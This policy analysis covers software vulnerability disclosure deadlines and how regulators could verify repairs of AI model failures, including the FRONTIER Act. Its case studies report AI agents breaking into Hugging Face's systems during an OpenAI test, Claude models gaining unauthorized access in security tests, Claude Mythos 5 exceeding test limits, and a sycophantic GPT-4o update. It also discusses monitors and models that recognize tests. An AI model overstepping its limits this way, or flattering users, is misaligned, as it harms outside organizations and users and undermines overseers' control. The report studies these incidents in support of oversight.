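The best-known data on how software vendors respond to disclosure come from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between vendors and the people who find flaws, and SecurityFocus, a public source of flaw information. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner.

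The 2010 journal version reports much the same effect, with disclosure making a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, if a maker had a 2% chance of releasing a patch for a flaw on any given day, half of such flaws would have a patch after about 34 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 4.7%, half would have one after about 14 days.

Makers also patched severe flaws faster than less severe ones, and open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, patched faster than other makers. Arora and colleagues found that makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, possibly because makers knew the center and valued its analysis.

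These estimates measure the effect of publishing a flaw, which is not quite the same as the effect of setting a deadline. Publication gives the maker an urgent reason to release a patch, because attackers then know about the flaw. A deadline works best if the maker patches the flaw in time, so that the finder never has to publish it unpatched.

McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, tested this more directly. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys information about flaws from researchers and reports it to software makers, had no fixed deadline until 4 August 2010, when it announced one of six months (about 182 days). McQueen and colleagues compared flaws that ZDI reported in the 87 days after the announcement with those from an equally long period about nine months earlier.

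| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median time from report to public announcement | 190 days | 118 days |
| Share that took more than six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Flaws announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

The share of late repairs halved. At the earlier rate of 51.8%, about 42 of the 81 later flaws would have missed the six-month mark, compared with the 21 that did. But ZDI also announced 12 flaws without a patch, and the earlier rate would have produced only one or two. So for every two flaws that makers repaired in time because of the deadline, roughly one more became public without a patch. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how quickly the patches followed, which the study did not measure.

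ZDI enforced its deadline, though not rigidly. It gave makers the same six months for the 172 flaws already waiting when the policy began, and eventually published 29 of them without a patch, 16 of those within days of the deadline. It waited into the seventh month for patches to nine of the 81 later flaws.

Other changes may explain part of the improvement. Google and the security company Rapid7 also announced deadlines in 2010, so makers might have been speeding up their repairs anyway. The comparison lacks a control group of makers that faced no new deadline.

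McQueen and colleagues were more doubtful about the shorter deadlines of the time, which were 45 days at CERT/CC and 60 at Google. Makers had fixed only 17% of the 473 flaws that ZDI had bought and later made public in less than 60 days. They sometimes moved much faster on flaws used at Pwn2Own, a well-publicized hacking contest. Competitors there used 15 previously undisclosed flaws between 2007 and 2010, and makers patched seven of them within 60 days, but five others still had no patch after more than 300 days.

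Publishing a flaw before a patch exists can also help attackers. The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published working attack code before the patch, attackers gained an average head start of 47 days, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Although publicity may lead the maker to release a patch sooner, companies that used the software took longer to address these flaws once they had one.

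The researchers acknowledged that some of the apparent increase in attacks may only be better detection, because published attack code helps security firms recognize attacks. The study also covered only flaws that attackers had used, so it cannot show how often publication leads to an attack. Not every finder publishes working attack code, and a finder can describe a flaw well enough for customers to protect themselves without giving attackers a finished tool.

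### Google Project Zero and its 90 days

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own, has the longest detailed record of using a strict deadline. Its researchers had previously let makers set the timetable for repairs for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team then gave every maker 90 days to make repairs.

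By February 2015, makers had fixed 154 of the flaws the team had reported, 85% of them within 90 days. Google also reported that makers had met the 90-day mark for 95% of the 73 flaws both reported and fixed since the previous October. The second figure is biased upward because a flaw reported in December could count only if its maker had already fixed it, and therefore in less than 90 days.

Google also introduced a 14-day extension that month. Some makers release patches on a fixed monthly schedule, and in one case the next release was due two days after the deadline. A maker can now get the extension if it commits to releasing the patch within those 14 days. Unlike a general grace window, the extension does not help a maker that has not started work.

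Since 2021, makers that meet the deadline have also had a further 30 days before Project Zero publishes the details, so that customers can install the patch. The current rules are:

| What the maker does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch within 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Commits to a patch by day 104 and delivers it | Day 120 at the latest |
| Has no patch by day 90 and no firm date | Day 90 |
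| Refuses to fix the flaw | As soon as it refuses |

Google Project Zero gives a software maker 7 days to fix a flaw, instead of 90, if attackers are already using it. The extension in these cases is three days, and if the maker releases a patch during the extension, Project Zero publishes the details on day 37.

Makers have mostly kept to these limits. Between the start of the extensions and July 2025, Project Zero had 1,927 flaws with a 90-day deadline. Makers fixed 1,629 of them, or 84.5%, within 90 days. Of the other 298, they fixed 238, or four in five, during the extension of up to two weeks. The team published the remaining 60, about 3% of the total, without a patch. The team has made only ten larger exceptions. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in the design of computer processors.

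The record is much better than the one McQueen and colleagues found at ZDI, and it suggests that 90 days is realistic for large makers, though it's less clear that small ones could do as well. According to Schoen (2022), 181 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021 were in Microsoft or Apple products, and these companies have engineers they can put on an urgent repair. Schoen also warns that the figures can shift just because researchers choose different products to study.

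Project Zero reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but again there is no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. If a maker postpones one repair to finish another, it hasn't become faster overall. Deadlines may have persuaded some companies to hire more engineers, which would speed up repairs overall, but Project Zero's figures can't show whether this happened.

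A patch also protects nobody until customers install it. A phone maker may need to add a chip company's patch to its own software before any phone receives it. Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 to speed this up (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the product and its maker, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Other companies that depend on the product then know to ask for the patch.

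Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list from this trial, shows how hard it is to track when repairs reach customers. By 3 November 2026, makers had closed 57 of that year's reports. For 46 of them, the team did not know when the repair had first reached a customer's device.

The list also shows more missed deadlines than in earlier years, though the sample is small. By the same date, the 90 days had run out for 46 of the 2026 reports. Makers had closed 37 in time and three in the following two weeks, while six, or 13%, remained unfixed. One of the six was only two days late. The other five were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, and three of those were more than four months overdue. Publicity from a team inside Google was evidently not enough to make Google meet the deadline.

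### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

All these deadlines date from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. AI models can now search far more code than makers can repair. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. It had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May 2026, according to a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

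Many of the reports were recent, so a low share of repairs doesn't by itself mean that maintainers were missing deadlines. The first 1,596 flaws, reported by May, allow a fairer test because maintainers had had at least 164 days to deal with them by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, 967 (61%) would still have been unpatched. The software makers that Project Zero reported flaws to left only about 3% unpatched after 104 days.

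The true gap may be somewhat smaller. In November, Anthropic stopped counting many reports it had found to be duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), and some of those probably date from before May. But the patched share would reach Project Zero's level only if nearly 60% of the May reports were removed from the count.

Maintainers do not seem to be ignoring the reports, since they had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087, or 71%. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they can't keep up, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Each report takes time to check, and many AI-assisted reports from other finders are wrong. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure, argues that the work of sorting reports now limits what disclosure programs can handle, and cites a rate of invalid reports as high as 80%.

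Anthropic's reports are probably much better than that. Anthropic asks outside security firms to check many of its findings, and they confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they reviewed. However, it reported 3,225 flaws directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

A deadline does little to shorten this kind of delay. Suppose a backlog keeps the maintainer in the earlier example from releasing a patch before day 120. A 60-day deadline would then leave the flaw public for 60 days and cost customers an extra $5.4 million, and the patch would arrive no sooner. Threatening a volunteer also makes less sense than threatening a company, because the volunteer may have no customers to lose and no budget for more staff.

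Companies that search their own code with AI may find it easier to fix flaws. HotHardware reports that customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that finds flaws and proposes patches, repaired 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is more than three times as many as Anthropic's open-source program could confirm in its first year, though these companies had chosen to look for flaws and had engineers to repair them, and their flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix.

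### Shorter deadlines and Europe's reporting duty

Despite the backlog, Anthropic is shortening its deadlines. In May 2026, it followed the industry's usual 90 days. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. Project Zero was still using 90 days in November.

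Attackers also have AI, which is a reason to move faster. A flaw that Claude can find may not stay secret for 90 days if other models can find it too. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that models are also good at working backwards from a patch to a working attack, which leaves customers less time to install the patch. This calls into question the 30 days that Anthropic and Project Zero both normally allow between releasing a patch and publishing the full technical details.

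But greater danger alone does not make a shorter deadline work. If a secret flaw in the earlier example cost customers $40,000 a day instead of $10,000, the best patch date for society would be day 30. But the maker would still take 60 days under a 30-day deadline, so the best deadline would still be 60 days. If AI instead cut the cost of producing a patch at any given speed by three quarters, the maker would meet a 30-day deadline, and that would be the best deadline.

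So a lot depends on whether AI reduces the work of making repairs. Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its report when its tools can produce one, and offers to help the maintainer finish it. This should save maintainers time writing patches, but it will help less if their main difficulty is checking them, since a faulty patch can break the software or create a new flaw.

Anthropic also promises not to send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a pace that the maintainer can sustain. This is sensible, but it means that some of the delay comes before the repair deadline starts to run. If a flaw waits 60 days to be reported and the maintainer then has 30 days to fix it, customers are no safer than under the old 90-day deadline. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet reported.

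Outsiders will be able to measure part of this wait. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details that does not reveal them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash and see when it recorded the flaw.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) adds legal reporting deadlines for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a repair or other protective measure becomes available, and it must also inform affected users. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

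These reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the Act does not create the same threat of publication. The reporting duty sets no deadline for repairs and does not cover flaws that nobody has yet exploited, which may include most of those Anthropic has reported. For unexploited flaws, the finder's deadline remains the main source of pressure to make repairs.

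The Act's wider duties begin on 11 December 2027 and could do more for repairs. Makers will have to fix flaws without delay and regularly test the security of their products, rather than wait for someone to report a flaw. A company that discovers a flaw in an open-source component it uses must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has developed. The Act largely exempts volunteers who maintain the component without selling it, but they could receive more patches from companies that use it.

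## What it takes to cure a failure in an AI model

After a company patches an ordinary software flaw, the researcher who reported it can usually rerun the same test to see whether the flaw is gone. This is harder with an AI model because the same question can get a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. There is also seldom a single faulty line to correct, since the model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training.

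A cure also has to stop the failure from recurring and deal with the harm it has already caused. California's attorney general insisted on both in the DoorDash case. Texas's AI act sets higher penalties for uncurable violations but leaves the courts to decide which violations are uncurable.

### Curable and incurable failures

Whether a company can cure a failure depends mostly on whether it can undo the harm. A regulator should believe that the company has cured the failure only if an outsider can check the repair.

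| | An outsider can check the repair | An outsider needs the company's help to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company can undo most of the harm | Missing notice | Biased score |
| The company may be unable to undo the harm | Dangerous advice; released open-weight model | Stolen model |

Cure periods work well for a missing notice because the company can add the notice and anyone can then read it. Most of the privacy violations that companies cured in Connecticut and New Jersey were of this kind.

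A company whose hiring model discriminates by age can rescore the applicants and reconsider the people it wrongly rejected, although others will have taken some of the jobs by then. An outsider could check the repair by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, but this requires access to the model, which employers use privately.

Anyone with an account can test whether a public chatbot has been fixed by repeating the question that once produced dangerous advice. But the test covers only the questions that person thinks to ask, and a better answer doesn't help somebody who has already taken the wrong dose of a medicine.

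After someone steals a model, the developer can fix the flaw in its security, but the thief can still run the model, alter it or pass it on. Outsiders can't see whether the developer has fixed the flaw, and even the developer may not know how many copies exist.

Outsiders can examine a repaired version of an open-weight model very thoroughly because anyone can download it, but the developer can't make anyone stop using the old version. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, ran an open-weight model on its own computers while investigating an intrusion. If the model's developer had released a corrected version that week, it would have had no effect on those computers until Hugging Face installed it. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute said of open models, "you can't roll these things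 back".

A failure can also become harder to cure with time. A company that catches a biased score within a day may be able to reverse every decision based on it, but after a year it probably can't.

### What each repair leaves behind

A developer can change the instructions it gives a model, withdraw the model, filter its inputs and outputs, limit who can use it or what it can reach, or retrain it. The times below for changing instructions, withdrawing a model and limiting access are based on documented cases, while those for filtering and retraining are rough estimates.

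| Repair | How soon | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The same day | A model that may not always follow them |
| Withdrawal | About a day, if the developer runs the model itself | Harm already done, and any faults in the replacement |
| Filter | Perhaps days or weeks | The fault, whenever the filter misses it |
| Changed access | Hours to days | A model that might do the same again if it regained access |
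| Retraining | Probably weeks or months | Possibly the same fault in situations nobody tested |

Withdrawal is quick only if the developer has an earlier version it can safely restore. A company with a single product and no earlier version would have to switch the service off, which gives it a reason to prefer a filter.

Filters can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report. The gap led Anthropic to rate the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as worse than it had before. Filters can also block the wrong people. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model because the filters on the commercial models they tried first could not tell an investigator from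 an attacker and refused their requests.

Retraining is the only one of these repairs that changes the model itself. But as Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?*, it can hide a fault instead of removing it. A company's own statement that it has cured a model is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone.

A single sixty-day deadline is far longer than a developer needs to withdraw a model, but it may be too short to retrain and test one. In Texas, a company that withdrew a faulty model on the first day would get the same protection as one that left it running for eight weeks while preparing a better version.

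### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so that was long enough to reach a great many of them.

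VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints from users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

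This makes it hard to say who discovered the failure. The testers suspected it but had not measured it, so they might not have had a reasonable basis for believing that a rule had been broken. If a law had rewarded companies for finding their own failures, OpenAI would have had more reason to follow up the suspicion. But it would also have had a reason to record the suspicion vaguely, in case a regulator later asked what the company knew.

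OpenAI published a statement on 29 April and a fuller account on 2 May. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. No regulator had sent a notice. OpenAI made the repair quickly under pressure from customers, who could see the fault for themselves.

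It is less clear whether the fault returned. OpenAI withdrew the update, and anyone could see that ChatGPT's tone had changed. But OpenAI also planned to adjust its training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, which suggests it did not think the older version was free of the problem. Its 2 May account gives no figures for sycophancy before and after the repair.

### When the victim finds out first

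In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that AI agents (models working on tasks by themselves) had broken into part of its systems. The company contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. They were OpenAI's, running in an internal test. The dates come from Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
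| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unexpected activity in a test; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After another alert, OpenAI makes repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests |
| 8 July | The repairs have failed |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
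| 19 July | A further alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI had several chances to find the problem before anyone outside the company did, and its attempted repair failed. If a regulator had sent a notice on 5 July and accepted a statement of cure on 6 July, it would have forgiven a failure that returned two days later and then harmed another company. A rule requiring OpenAI to show several weeks of clean test results would have caught the failure's return, but only if testing had continued during those weeks.

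Once OpenAI had made the link, it quickly stopped the test, on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down the family of experimental models mainly responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it. The next day it found one more version from the same family still running. Finding and shutting down every version took nine days, even though OpenAI had never released the model and it existed only on systems OpenAI controlled.

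OpenAI also changed how it supervises its tests. Automated monitors now read models' reasoning in many more of its training runs and evaluations and alert staff to suspicious activity. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests across the company and setting clearer rules about who decides.

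OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but an incident whose details are known is easier to catch than a new one. As of 28 July, the company's review had found nothing else as serious, only a few lesser cases involving accounts on other services. Shutting down the model prevents it from repeating the failure but doesn't show whether its successors would.

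The public record of the case is unusually full. Besides the statements from both companies, OpenAI staff discussed the case at a security conference in early August, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigate how its models had behaved.

### Whether a self-discovery rule would have covered it

OpenAI would probably have received no credit under rules like the EPA's. It disclosed its role within about a day of finding the link, which would have met both the EPA's 21-day limit and a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's. But Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police, and the EPA gives no credit once a third party has complained. The harm to Hugging Face might also have ruled out credit.

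The start of the time limit is open to argument. The EPA's 21 days start when any employee has good reason to suspect a violation. For the intrusion, that was probably 20 July. But if the unexpected activity inside OpenAI had itself broken a rule, the period could have started on 27 June and ended on 18 July, three days before the disclosure.

A defense worded like the one in Texas would be easier to claim. OpenAI could argue that it discovered the failure through an internal review, or even that Hugging Face's announcement was feedback from someone who believed a violation had occurred. The company would then get full protection for a discovery that another company had largely made.

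Neither result is very satisfying. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not who was behind it, so OpenAI's admission gave Hugging Face and the police information they needed. The two companies' announcements came five days apart, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company that expects no credit for disclosing second has less reason to make such an admission, particularly if it thinks nobody will trace the failure to it. By staying silent, OpenAI might not have avoided detection for long, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found signs of OpenAI's systems.

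A self-discovery rule might have done more good in June, when OpenAI still had the first chance to act. A credit that required a proper investigation of each serious alert could have given OpenAI more reason to stop the test. But the rule would have had to apply to warning signs that appeared before any outsider was hurt, and most laws penalize harm or a breach of duty, not underestimating an alert.

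### Searching old records

In a contrasting case, Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents during security tests. It found the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 records of past tests, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a setup error had given them one.

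The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic came across the records about seven months later, in August, while preparing material for METR to review, so outside scrutiny helped the company find its own failure before the reviewers had looked at anything. Anthropic told everyone affected and then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

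This is much closer to what a self-disclosure credit is meant to reward. But the first search was incomplete when Anthropic published its results, and a regulator that had closed the case on 30 July would have missed a quarter of the known incidents. Claude also did much of the checking on other Claude models. An outsider would want to know how often Claude overlooks an incident, which Anthropic could measure by planting known examples among the records.

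Outside testers found another failure that same summer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended limits of a security test in nine of 43 runs. The model's actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time, but it no longer does so by default.

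That change protects the public during tests, but it fixes the institute's procedure, not the model. The case also shows how a credit like the EPA's could backfire. If developers lost the credit when a government tester found a failure, they might be less willing to let governments test their models.

### Checking a repair from outside

A later tester can at least compare a repaired model with the nine failures in 43 runs. If the repaired model completed the same 43 runs without a failure, that would be a clear improvement on 21%, but it would not prove a cure, because the true failure rate could still be almost 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. A tester would need about 300 runs without a failure to lower that upper limit to 1%.

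Rare failures require far more tests. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. A tester who tried 1,000 conversations would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without dangerous advice. Yet at a rate of one in 10,000, 500 million weekly users having one conversation each would get dangerous advice 50,000 times a week.

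These calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A regulator would therefore also want records from real use, which usually only the developer has.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence a reviewer could ask for into four types: how the company says it governs itself, its internal procedures, how staff apply them, and its models and technical systems. A reviewer checking a missing notice needs almost none of this evidence. For a stolen or retrained model, the technical systems matter most, and developers are most reluctant to give reviewers access to them.

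The reluctance is partly reasonable, since a careless or dishonest reviewer could leak a model or reveal a weakness in its security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest limiting each reviewer's access and logging what they read. They also warn that an inaccurate review can give a false sense of security, and that checking whether a company follows its safety framework is different from checking whether the framework is good enough.

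In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

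The review, published on 20 October, was useful because METR saw more than the public did. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their review as "relatively lightweight", worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test for themselves whether a particular repair had worked. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

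METR had much deeper access for two reports, published on 5 November, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), this time Anthropic did remove material, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

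The October reviewers could publish their whole review. The November reviewers saw more, but had to ask readers to trust them on most of the important evidence. A regulator with the right to see the uncut version would not have to choose between seeing more evidence and publishing a full review. Hochberg makes a related proposal that developers report failures, repairs and independent checks of the results to an independent body.

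Even with full access, a reviewer would still need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for the most dangerous failures, but it matters less for a biased score, which a reviewer can check by comparing results across age groups with ordinary statistics.

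In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much a review establishes. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, reviewers depend heavily on what the company tells them. The highest would rule out any significant deception, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They recommend the second-lowest level as a near-term goal for leading developers.

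A review can also go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues propose that a review's conclusions expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year in ChatGPT. An annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require from 2028, could have confirmed that a fault was fixed in one of those versions and missed its return in the next.

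## Proposals to protect frontier developers that report and correct failures

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would have outside verifiers assess the largest frontier developers throughout the year. Other proposals would shield developers from lawsuits, or protect staff who report mistakes or outsiders who test models. No AI proposal so far clearly does all three things needed to get developers to correct themselves: reward them for looking for problems, cover serious failures, and have someone check the fixes.

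### Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model |
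| Large | Revenue above $50 million, spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The bill defines them as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models the developer uses only internally. It must report at least every six months.

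A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private organizations to act as verifiers. In support of an earlier draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal regulator. Trahan is one of the bill's two lead sponsors.

A verifier that depends on a developer for its fees may be reluctant to criticize that developer. The bill addresses this mainly by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make. This gives the verifier a strong reason to put deficiencies in writing, and perhaps to recommend more repairs than necessary. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed verifier is immune from claims over catastrophic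 harm unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has to respond. The deadlines are shorter if, between regular reports, the verifier decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, that the repairs it recommended are no longer enough, or that the developer's account of its repairs is no longer accurate. The verifier has seven days to report such a finding. The table shows the latest dates for a report that reaches the developer on 1 March.

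| Step | Regular report | Urgent report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do | 15 March | 8 March |
| Verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough | 22 March | 15 March |
| Developer sends the government its response and the verifier's opinion | 31 March | 22 March |

These deadlines apply to the paperwork. The bill sets no date by which the developer must finish the repair.

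The bill also gives developers a long grace window. If it became law on 1 January 2027 and the government licensed the first verifier with room for a client on 1 October, a very large developer would have until 1 October 2028 to hire a verifier. The first regular report might not arrive until the spring of 2029.

### Whether a developer has to make the repair

A developer that refused to make a recommended repair would probably not be breaking the bill's verification rules. It could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, withholding access, missing a required report, or misrepresenting or omitting material facts in its response to the government, but the bill lists no such penalty for failing to make the repair. A developer could state that it intended to do nothing, and even if the verifier called this inadequate, the developer would owe no penalty as long as it reported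 all this honestly and on time.

Other parts of the bill might still force the developer to fix the deficiency. The developer can owe up to $1 million a day if the deficiency also breaks a commitment in its own safety framework. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These could conceivably require developers to fix deficiencies, but the phrase appears among the rules for verifiers and may refer only to a verifier's own shortcomings.

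The government can order an extra assessment at any time, either to check that the developer has carried out a repair or to test the verifier's findings. This is one of the bill's best features, since OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 failed within days. A verifier that discovers a broken promise must report it within a week. But the developer owes a penalty only if its statement was misleading at the time or if it has broken some other rule. Texas, by contrast, penalizes a company for breaking the promises in its statement of cure.

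The bill would also put some public pressure on the developer by requiring it to publish a summary and a redacted copy of a regular report within 30 days of receiving it. The public would therefore learn about the deficiency, but the bill doesn't require the developer to publish the verifier's later opinion on the repair.

The bill does much less to reward a developer for finding its own failures. It offers no self-disclosure credit, so a developer that reports an incident promptly avoids only the penalty for reporting late. But a weakness in a model is not in itself a violation, so a developer that discovers one has less to fear than Coors did when it discovered its illegal emissions. The verifier would do most of the extra searching for failures.

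Under the bill, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Under current state laws, these count only if someone is hurt. The break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report it after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

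An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have protected employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill omits this protection. Its sponsors built the bill from the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases, so they may want to pass the protection separately. Without the protection, a verifier would be less likely to hear about a failure that managers had left out of the records.

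### Emergency orders and the chance to cure

The only leniency the bill offers for correcting a dangerous failure comes when the government is about to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The process then has several steps:

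1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to cure the problem and be heard. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can act at once, but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to cure afterwards.
2. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide.
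3. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the conditions stated in it, or once the danger has passed. A developer that applies for this gets an answer within 14 days.

The timetable is tight for the government too. If a developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and the decision came on day 40, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

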